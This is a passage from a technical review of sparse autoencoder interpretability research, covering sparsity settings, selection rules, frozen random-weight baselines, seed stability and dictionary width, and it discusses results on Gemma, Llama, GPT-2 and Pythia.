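Setting $L_0$ too high also causes mixing. In the 50-feature example, an SAE with an $L_0$ of 18 still learned many correct latents, while mixing affected every latent in an SAE with an $L_0$ of 5. FVE can't be used to identify the right $L_0$, because reconstruction generally improves with more active latents.

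For language models, where the true $L_0$ is unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose projecting each activation onto every decoder direction and sorting the results. If each latent represents one feature, most latents are unrelated to a given activation and their projections should be close to zero, but if latents mix many features, more of the projections will be large. They therefore use the size of the $n$-th largest projection as a sign of mixing, with $n$ well above any plausible $L_0$. In the 50-feature example, this projection was smallest at the true $L_0$ of 11.

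They tested the method on BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b. With $n$ set to 16,000, the projection rose sharply when $L_0$ fell below about 200. In tests on more than 100 tasks, simple classifiers that used a few latents to detect concepts also worked best at an $L_0$ of around 200. SAEs for Llama-3.2-1b gave a similar result. Many published SAEs have an $L_0$ below 100, so if the finding is general, many of them mix features.

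The Gemma result is encouraging but indirect. In layer 5, the projection stays low over a wide range of $L_0$ above 200, so it rules out low values better than it identifies a correct one. There may also be no single correct value. In layer 12, with an $L_0$ of 750, some of the SAE's latents seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that $L_0$ was too low for some latents and too high for others.

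### The shapes that each rule can separate

In the synthetic data so far, every feature has been a single direction. Hindupur and colleagues consider concepts whose activations form other shapes, and argue that each selection rule can isolate only some of these concepts.

A selection rule can be described as replacing the encoder's raw output with the closest list of numbers the rule allows. ReLU allows any list without negative numbers, and TopK also limits how many can be nonzero. The allowed lists determine where in activation space each latent is active.

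With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active when $w \cdot x + b$ exceeds a threshold, which happens on one side of a flat boundary. The latent can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose the activations for one concept form a small cluster around the origin, and those for another form a ring around that cluster. Any flat boundary with the whole cluster on one side also has part of the ring on that side, so no single latent can isolate the inner concept.

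TopK selects latents by comparing their values with each other. If the biases are zero, multiplying an activation by 10 multiplies every latent's value by 10, so their order doesn't change and the same latents are active. In that case, TopK distinguishes concepts by their angle and not by their distance from the origin. It can't reliably separate the cluster from the ring either.

TopK's fixed number of active latents is also a problem when some concepts need more dimensions than others. In an experiment with clusters in a 128-dimensional space, TopK SAEs had high errors on clusters with more dimensions than $k$. ReLU and JumpReLU adjusted the number of active latents to some extent. In another experiment, with clusters in two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a cluster well if a straight line could separate it from the others, and poorly if not. Hindupur and colleagues found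 similar limitations in a small transformer trained on formal languages and in the image model DINOv2.

They designed SpaDE to avoid both problems. Each latent has a point in activation space, and the encoder computes the squared distance from the activation to every point. Sparsemax then turns these distances into weights that add to 1. With squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 3, and a scaling factor of 1, the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. An activation close to one point may use a single latent, while one between several points uses more.

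SpaDE separated the difficult clusters in these experiments, but it resembles soft clustering because its reconstruction is a weighted average of decoder directions plus a bias. It can represent a curved shape with many latents, each covering a small patch. These latents may describe the shape well, but they aren't a faithful feature basis in the usual sense.

The geometric account is most useful as a warning that two SAEs can find different concepts because their selection rules can separate different shapes. It doesn't explain Korznikov and colleagues' results, because their features are all single directions and the number active at a time varies by about the same amount in both data sets. Yet TopK recovers 99.9% of the features in one data set and 43% in the other, a difference more likely caused by the unequal feature frequencies.

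### Matryoshka SAEs on real models

A Matryoshka SAE tries to get better features by making reconstruction harder. Its latents have a fixed order, and the training loss adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries:

$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents, and the largest $m$ is the full width. A BatchTopK version adds only an auxiliary loss term for dead latents.

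The nested dictionaries discourage feature absorption, as the earlier example of pigs and mammals shows. Suppose both features have a strength of 1 and perpendicular directions, and the smallest dictionary contains the "mammal" latent but not the "pig" latent. On a token about a pig, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if "mammal" is active and 2 if it isn't. An ordinary SAE could represent both features with the combined "pig" latent and leave "mammal" inactive, which would use one fewer active latent. The smallest dictionary can't use the combined latent, so "mammal" has to stay active for pigs too.

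The first latents in a Matryoshka SAE must work well both alone and as part of the full dictionary. This probably explains why it reconstructed worse than TopK and BatchTopK in SAEBench, even though it led on several tests of how well latents separate concepts. A researcher choosing among these designs by FVE would have rejected the one that did better on those tests.

How much this proves depends on how reliable the tests are, which Chanin checked in three ways. The first was to score the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds to see how noisy each test is. The second was to train SAEs on synthetic data and compare each test's scores with how well the SAEs had found the true features. The third was to apply each test to SAEs during training and see whether its scores distinguished early versions from later ones.

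The most reliable test was a version of sparse probing called sae-probes. Sparse probing chooses the few latents most relevant to a concept and measures how well a simple classifier can detect the concept from them. The test's reliability lends some support to the Gemma-2-2b result in *Sparse but Wrong*, which also relies on sparse probing. But Chanin found that even sae-probes did not reliably distinguish variants of the same design.

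That is a particular problem for small architectural changes. A test may show that a Matryoshka SAE separates concepts better than a TopK SAE, but not that a pre-encoder bias improves a TopK SAE's latents. Synthetic data is another way to test such changes, as long as it resembles real activations closely enough.

### More realistic synthetic data

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that independent features are unrealistic. In real text, "pig" and "farm" occur together more often than they would by chance, and "pig" implies "mammal". The researchers argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, so failing the simple one still counts against an SAE.

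That argument doesn't account for how crowded Korznikov and colleagues' data is. They use 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, so the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.37. In the standard *SynthSAEBench* data set, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, it is 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2b would need about a billion features to be as crowded as the *SynthSAEBench* data. Independence makes Korznikov and colleagues' test easier than a realistic one, but the crowding probably makes it much harder.

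The benchmark's data includes the relationships between features that the simpler data lacks. To make features correlated, the benchmark draws correlated Gaussian numbers, one for each feature, and activates a feature when its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 are also divided among 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and no two children of the same parent can be active together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

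About 34 features are active at a time. Relative to a typical feature, the interference between them is about half as strong as in Korznikov and colleagues' data. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Even a perfect SAE of that width could have latents for only a quarter of the features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on this data at $L_0$ values from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. None came close to perfect on every measure. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best, and their latents best indicated when a feature was active, but their FVE was poor. Matching Pursuit SAEs had good FVE but did poorly on those two feature measures. Both patterns also occur on real language models, so the gap between reconstruction and feature quality isn't due only to independent features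 or extreme crowding.

The Matryoshka result conflicts with Korznikov and colleagues' test on the benchmark, in which Matryoshka had the worst match of the four designs. Several differences between the tests could be responsible. Korznikov and colleagues used $k = 20$ and $k = 100$, well below and well above the true $L_0$ of 34. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw Matryoshka SAEs do worse at low $L_0$, apparently because many latents died. This could explain the result at $k = 20$ but not at $k = 100$.

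The two groups also measured the match between latents and features differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired each latent with a different feature before averaging the cosine similarities. Korznikov and colleagues compared each feature with its nearest latent, so one latent could count for several features. Neither difference establishes why the results differ, and Korznikov and colleagues' table doesn't show how much the scores vary between seeds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK among their five designs, so its large lead in the other study is also unconfirmed.

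Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum standard, since a design that fails on data built exactly as SAEs assume is unlikely to succeed on a language model. This is reasonable, but not certain, because the directions of the artificial features are mostly random. A language model's training could place features that often occur together at nearly right angles, where they interfere less. An SAE might then find real features more easily than artificial ones, even if the real data were more complicated in every other way.

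## Autoencoders with random, frozen weights

Researchers can measure how much of an SAE's score depends on what it has learned, even though nobody knows the true features of a language model. Korznikov and colleagues did this by fixing some of an SAE's weights at random values, training the rest, and comparing the result with a fully trained SAE. The restricted SAEs were clearly worse at reconstructing activations, but some nearly matched the fully trained SAE on tests that researchers use as evidence of good features.

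### Three limits on learning

A frozen decoder keeps its directions at their random starting values, so training can change only the encoder and the biases. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or above. A frozen encoder keeps its rows at their random starting values, so training can change only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active.

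Korznikov and colleagues trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs had 32 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions (73,728 latents for Gemma). Each restricted SAE used the same training data, data order and settings as its fully trained counterpart. The table shows the results for layer 12 of Gemma at an $L_0$ of 160, averaged over three seeds.

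| SAE | JumpReLU: FVE | JumpReLU: unexplained variance | BatchTopK: FVE | BatchTopK: unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | | 0.852 | |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.789 | +43% | 0.785 | +45% |
| Frozen decoder | 0.578 | 2.9 times | 0.570 | 2.9 times |
| Frozen encoder | 0.609 | 2.6 times | 0.475 | 3.5 times |

Results vary by at most 0.004 between seeds, so all these differences are real. Korznikov and colleagues report that the soft-frozen decoder loses 7 to 8% of the variance that the trained SAE explains. The same loss is more than 40% of the unexplained variance. It is also about as large as the effect of the selection rule, since the soft-frozen JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs explain about as much variance as a fully trained ReLU SAE.

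The directions of the frozen decoder in the table were drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they tend to point where the activations vary most. When Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions uniformly instead, the BatchTopK SAE's FVE fell from 0.570 to 0.430.

### Interpretability, probing and editing

To measure interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 200 random latents from the texts that activated it most. A second copy of the model used the description to predict which of 100 other texts activated the latent. Half of those texts did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the one with a soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88.

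They also ran sparse probing, with one latent and with five, and an editing test called RAVEL. RAVEL copies latent values from one token to another to change a single fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak. The scores below are for the BatchTopK SAEs in the previous table.

| SAE | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
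|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract says that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline matches the trained SAE on both tests. Classifiers that use five latents from the soft-frozen SAE are wrong 28% of the time, compared with 15% for the trained SAE.

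Across all layers, designs and ways of drawing the random weights, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on FVE, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The other 19 comparisons are weak evidence that the trained and frozen SAEs are equally good, because each uses only three seeds and the trained BatchTopK SAE's RAVEL score has a spread of 0.049 across seeds.

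### The lazy training hypothesis

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs undergo lazy training, a process described in deep learning theory in which a network fits its data through very small changes to its initial weights. On this view, an SAE reduces its error mostly by slightly adjusting random directions, without discovering new ones.

The evidence comes from the early training of a JumpReLU SAE. After 5% of training, its FVE was 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions were still close to their starting points. After 10%, the FVE was 0.82 and many cosine similarities with the starting directions were still around 0.8. But the rise from 0.80 to 0.86 removed 30% of the variance left unexplained at the 5% mark, so the SAE still had a good deal to learn. Measurements from the first tenth of training also can't show how far the directions had turned by the end.

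A calculation in the paper's appendix also supports the hypothesis. If a feature points in an arbitrary direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, the probability is below $10^{-315}$ that any of the 73,728 starting directions has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. A soft-frozen decoder therefore has essentially no chance of matching the feature exactly.

It can still get surprisingly close. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees. If a latent starts with the direction $r$, and a feature has the perpendicular direction $u$, training can move the latent to

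$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 requires a lot of learning. Starting from whichever latent happens to be closest to the feature, the similarity could reach about 0.67. That would still not count as recovery under the threshold of 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues used on synthetic data.

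Several such latents together can explain more of a feature than one can alone. One latent with a similarity of 0.6 can explain at most 36% of the feature's squared length. Four latents that contain the same $u$ but have different random parts can together explain about 69%, because the random parts largely average out. A soft-frozen SAE could therefore represent a feature fairly well with a group of latents, even though none of them points in the feature's direction.

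### Tightening the limit

Korznikov and colleagues also trained BatchTopK SAEs with stricter limits. The last row of this table is the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, the natural end point because the soft-frozen decoders also start from random directions. The third column gives the highest similarity a latent can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction.

| Lowest allowed cosine | Largest turn | Highest similarity | FVE | Unexplained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
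|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | | 1 | 0.852 | | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.785 | +45% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.734 | +80% | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.691 | +109% | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.430 | +285% | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Letting each decoder direction turn by 18 degrees raises FVE by 0.261, which is 62% of the difference between the frozen decoder and the fully trained SAE. Small turns therefore account for most of the improvement in reconstruction, which supports part of the lazy training hypothesis. But because these turns are learned, the soft-frozen decoder isn't a random baseline in the ordinary sense.

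RAVEL scores follow a similar pattern, with most of the improvement coming from the first 18 degrees. One-latent probing scores barely change, and the fully frozen decoder scores slightly higher than the three soft-frozen ones. This kind of probing therefore doesn't measure how closely decoder directions match features.

### Why some tests miss the difference

The interpretability score and sparse probing depend only on when and how strongly latents are active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still has a fully trainable encoder, so its latents can learn to respond to recognizable patterns in text even if their decoder directions are poor. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for these two tests. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so training the encoder clearly makes a difference to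 that score.

The random SAEs also benefit in sparse probing from having so many latents to choose from, because a few of 73,728 random latents will detect a concept reasonably well by chance. Korznikov and colleagues give the same explanation, but it can't account for the soft-frozen SAE's high interpretability score, because that test used randomly chosen latents.

RAVEL has a different weakness, which is that an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because the score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves the others alone. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama had an FVE of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, but it still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. These close scores probably show only that none of the SAEs could edit facts well.

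Sparsity alone can also produce a good score. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on AlphaEarth and Tessera, two data sets that represent each patch of land by a vector computed from satellite images. With 16 active latents, fully trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variance unexplained on AlphaEarth and 8.4% on Tessera, while SAEs with a frozen random decoder left 22% and 47%. But on AlphaEarth, 88% of the trained SAE's latents and 89% of the frozen one's matched at most one of 20 kinds of land, such as cropland or water.

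Most of the latents in both SAEs matched nothing, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the SAEs learned specific concepts. To count as a match, a latent that is active only on one kind of land must be active on at least 30% of it. The average latent is active on 1.6% of all pixels, so few latents can match even one kind of land, and hardly any can match several. Benson and colleagues therefore attribute the specificity to sparsity and the better reconstruction to learning.

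### Tests that detect learned directions

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) had already used a frozen decoder as a control. In the task it studies, GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The paper tests SAEs by changing a few of their latents to make the model behave as if the names or their order were different. SAEs trained on sentences from this task did much better with a learned decoder than with a frozen one. However, the frozen SAEs did about as well as ordinary SAEs trained on general text, which are closer to the ones researchers normally use.

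A random encoder also does poorly on some practical tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random encoder of the same width, 131,072 latents, at matching equivalent terms. It measures performance by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in a ranked list. On the biomedical tasks, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random encoder, which did worse than the original activations. The control wasn't perfectly matched, because the random encoder had the right average $L_0$ but used only 50 latents on a typical input.

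*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) used SAEs with frozen decoders on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. These SAEs have an L1 penalty, so their $L_0$ can vary.

| Model and layer | Trained: unexplained variance | Trained: $L_0$ | Frozen decoder: unexplained variance | Frozen decoder: $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 10.5% | 552 | 18.5% | 1,177 |
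| SigLIP, layer 11 | 9.6% | 223 | 14.0% | 929 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 4.5% | 76 | 10.7% | 389 |

The frozen SAEs leave 46% to 138% more variance unexplained despite using two to five times as many active latents. The gap would presumably be larger at equal $L_0$.

Li also removed one latent's contribution from the activations, did the same with its closest match in another SAE, and compared the changes in the vision model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the first change's squared size. Between trained SAEs, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model and layer. When the second SAE had a frozen decoder, none of the 3,200 pairs passed in any of the three settings.

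This result was almost inevitable. When the change is measured before the later layers process it, a pair can pass only if its two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.87. In these models' 768 dimensions, the closest of 6,144 random directions typically has a similarity of only about 0.13 with a given latent's direction. The control confirms that the test detects differences in direction, but random directions are a weak baseline.

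Li's other control is stricter because the SAE learns its directions. Li trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations. Only one of 5,120 pairs passed, so matching the covariance is not enough to reproduce the trained latents. But for SigLIP, the SAEs trained on noise left 10.6% of the noise's variance unexplained, close to the 9.6% for real activations. They needed almost four times as many active latents to do so. An SAE can therefore have a high FVE on data that contains no sparse features.

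### What follows for metrics and for SAEs

The frozen baselines are strong evidence that a good score on one-latent probing or RAVEL doesn't prove an SAE has learned the right directions. They are much weaker evidence that trained SAEs have learned the wrong ones, because a tie on a test that can't distinguish learned directions from random ones could occur whether the learned directions are right or wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise concludes from these baselines that an SAE can score well on these tests even when training has hardly changed its directions.

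FVE separates trained SAEs from frozen ones more consistently than the other measures do. But it isn't a good measure of feature recovery, because on synthetic data trained SAEs reached an FVE of about 0.7 while recovering almost none of the true features.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, with several seeds where possible, and comparing the gaps on each metric separately. They say their work is "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". The recommendation is sensible, but a small architectural change, such as a new selection rule, also needs a comparison with the old version, because the new rule could beat every frozen baseline and still find no more features than the old one.

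### Clustering as a simpler baseline

K-means clustering assigns each activation to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of the activations assigned to it, and repeats. In SAE terms, each centre is a decoder direction. Only one latent is active on each token, always with a value of 1, so clustering doesn't treat activations as sums of features.

After correcting the mismatch between definitions of explained variance, StefanHex found that k-means, with as many clusters as the comparison SAEs had latents (about 4,000 or 16,000), explained 72% to 87% of the variance in two layers of Pythia-70M. The SAEs often explained more than 90%, but with many active latents per token. An FVE of 0.8 is therefore poor evidence that a model's activations are sparse sums of features, at least in a model this small.

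StefanHex described this as a weekend experiment and thought the corrected result wasn't evidence for or against SAEs. The SAEs may have been weak, and may have had fewer passes through their training data than k-means did. A reader who tried to reproduce the result on Pythia initially got only 60% variance explained. Another tried GPT-2 with 3,072 clusters and got about 87%, compared with 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents, so clustering left about 2.6 times as much variance unexplained.

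Clustering may also work less well on larger models. Activations in a small model may depend mostly on the current token, in which case a cluster for each common token would explain much of the variance. If a larger model's activations combine information about the token, the topic and the sentence, k-means would need a separate centre for every common combination, whereas an SAE could reuse the same latents across combinations.

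## Retraining with another seed or dictionary width

Changing only the random seed hardly affects an SAE's FVE, which had a spread of about 0.001 across seeds in GELU-1L, but it can change most of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that two runs with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents.

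### Matching two dictionaries

An SAE's latents have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their latents first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

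The main test used SAEs with 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-160M, all trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Most pairs of latents were either close matches or nearly unrelated, so the 42% figure isn't just a product of the matching threshold.

Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being unmatched in each of the other runs, only about 1% would be unmatched in all eight. The mismatches are therefore concentrated in certain latents, while others recur reliably.

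Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its paired latent in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss concepts that another run finds.

Sharing fell as the SAEs became wider or used more active latents, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. In the 2026 version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that TopK SAEs may agree less because their output jumps when one latent replaces another in the top $k$, which could make training more likely to settle on different solutions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct a single dominant direction without error, so such a direction can add to the disagreement.

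### The latents that don't recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often each latent recurs across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$, changing only the initial weights. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

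About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they recurred in at most 5%. The average latent recurred in about 75% of runs, compared with a sharing rate of 42% on Pythia. The two studies used different models, layers and widths, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder rows to match.

The researchers then set groups of latents to zero to measure how much the stable and unstable ones contributed. Unstable latents are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents. Although this removed about 1.6 times as many activations as removing the stable latents, it changed FVE only slightly and harmed GPT-2's predictions much less. Two runs can therefore have almost the same FVE partly because the latents they disagree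 on contribute little to it.

The unstable latents also tend to respond to simpler patterns. An automated description of an unstable latent might read "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while one for a stable latent refers to the phrase "no longer" and similar negations. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. As with the rare features in synthetic data, though, a latent can be important even if it contributes little to FVE.

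### Two bases of one plane

An unstable latent's direction might be missing from another SAE, or the other SAE might represent the same part of activation space with different directions. The second possibility is easiest to see in a plane. Suppose one SAE has four latents for the plane, pointing right, left, up and down, and another has four pointing along the diagonals. The first SAE reconstructs the point (3, 4) as

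$$3\,(1, 0) + 4\,(0, 1)$$

and the second reconstructs it as

$$4.95\,(0.71,\, 0.71) + 0.71\,(-0.71,\, 0.71)$$

Both SAEs reconstruct the point exactly, up to rounding, with two active latents each. The same is true of almost every other point in the plane, so neither SAE is better on FVE or $L_0$. The closest directions in the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of 0.71, just enough to count as a match. In four dimensions, a similar change of basis can lower the highest similarity to 0.5, so that no directions match.

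Sparse data can break the tie, as in the earlier example of two rotated factors, so the ambiguity is worst when the activations have no preferred directions. An L1 penalty can also break the tie because it grows with total activation, which for (3, 4) is 7 in the first SAE and about 5.7 in the second. If the points aren't spread evenly around the plane, one set of directions will have a lower average penalty.

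Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this kind of ambiguity in GPT-2. They trained a classifier to recognize unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run, and it worked almost as well in other runs, so unstable latents tend to occupy the same region each time. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also described another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own main directions did.

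However, the region is large. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable latents fill 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while the stable ones fill about 80%. The stable set is also about five times as large, and a larger set of directions tends to fill a space more evenly. Even random subspaces of this size, roughly 450 dimensions or more, overlap heavily, so the classifier is better evidence for a shared region than the overlap is.

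A synthetic test supports the explanation only in part. Its data had 80 features in general directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time. Different bases of the plane can't fully explain a rate that low. If each SAE had spread 20 latents around the plane, nearly all would have had a match within 45 degrees by chance. The SAEs probably used only a few latents for the plane, or mixed it with other directions.

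Gerasimov and colleagues show that unstable latents are unlikely to be pure noise, but they don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model comes from a choice of basis.

### Stability and FVE in different designs

The same study compared several selection rules on GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK, one of the designs in this table, trains a single SAE to reconstruct well at several values of $k$.

| SAE | $L_0$ | FVE | Unexplained variance relative to TopK with $k = 64$ | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
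|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | +55% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | +15% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | +7% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | −9% | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | +28% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | −9% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 0% | 9.7% | 52.3% |

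Moving from ReLU to TopK at about the same $L_0$ raises FVE by 0.059 but makes unstable latents about 30 times as common. Someone choosing by FVE would pick TopK and get a less reproducible dictionary. The trade-off isn't strict, since JumpReLU with 93 active latents has the same FVE as TopK with 80 and a third as many unstable latents. BatchTopK matches TopK on every measure here, although its FVE was 0.051 higher on GELU-1L with 256 active latents.

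The ranking of designs by stability is less certain than it appears in the table. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) found that TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent of seven designs on Pythia-160M, ahead of ReLU SAEs. The paper used the settings for each design that gave the most agreement between runs, so sparsity and FVE may have differed between designs. It also averaged cosine similarity over all matched pairs, which lowered the result for ReLU SAEs because many of their latents were rarely active and matched poorly.

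The average similarity of about 0.80 for TopK isn't comparable with a sharing rate either. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only 50% of latents would count as shared.

### Pooling several dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues also got high stability and high FVE together. They collected the decoder directions from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 directions that recurred most often. They used these as the starting dictionary of a new SAE, which they trained for about 2 million more tokens.

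The new SAE had almost the same FVE as a standard one and far fewer unstable latents. It scored slightly higher on sparse probing with one latent (0.673 versus 0.656) and on automated interpretability (0.850 versus 0.818). An SAE built from the directions that recurred least often did worse than one that started from random weights and trained for the same short time.

The latents are stable partly because the researchers selected directions that recurred. The more informative result is that this selection barely reduced FVE, though that doesn't show that a single training run could do as well. The extra training also made some of the latents less stable again, which suggests that some unstable directions help reconstruction a little. That would explain why ordinary training keeps producing them.

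### More training and more data

Dictionaries keep changing after the reconstruction has stopped improving much. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000. Liu measured agreement by finding each latent's closest direction in the other SAE and averaging the cosine similarities. The average reached 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries of the same size.

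*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when training is short, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between two runs' decoder directions is still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. Stopping training when the loss levels off could therefore leave much of the dictionary dependent on the seed.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B and used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent to match each one with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

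| Training tokens | BatchTopK: shared latents | ReLU: shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

After 5 million training tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the SAEs trained on 500 million, and after 25 million it was closer still. However, Ghosh and colleagues measured reconstruction by loss recovered, and even poor SAEs score well on that metric, so FVE might have taken longer to level off.

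The sharing rates may also overstate agreement between seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. With so many latents, that would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same weights. If they did, the table isolates the effect of the data, and SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less.

More training doesn't eliminate unstable latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, their share fell at first but levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. Ghosh and colleagues' theoretical analysis offers a reason to expect this. They prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same dictionary if, among other conditions, training finds the best solution and only one dictionary achieves it. When several dictionaries are equally good, more data can't determine which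 one an SAE learns.

### Changing only the width

If the network has a definite set of features, a wide enough dictionary should reveal all of them, and further latents should add nothing new. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be split into smaller ones).

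Across eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, mean squared error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, so the largest SAE left 58% less variance unexplained. However, $L_0$ also rose from 35 to 44. The last doubling of width reduced the error by only 6%.

Stitching moves latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one to test what the extra latents do. Suppose an activation has a component of 4 along some direction. If the narrower SAE lacks that direction, adding a latent that contributes 4 along it removes a squared error of 16. If the narrower SAE already represents the component correctly, adding the same latent brings the total to 8 and creates a squared error of 16.

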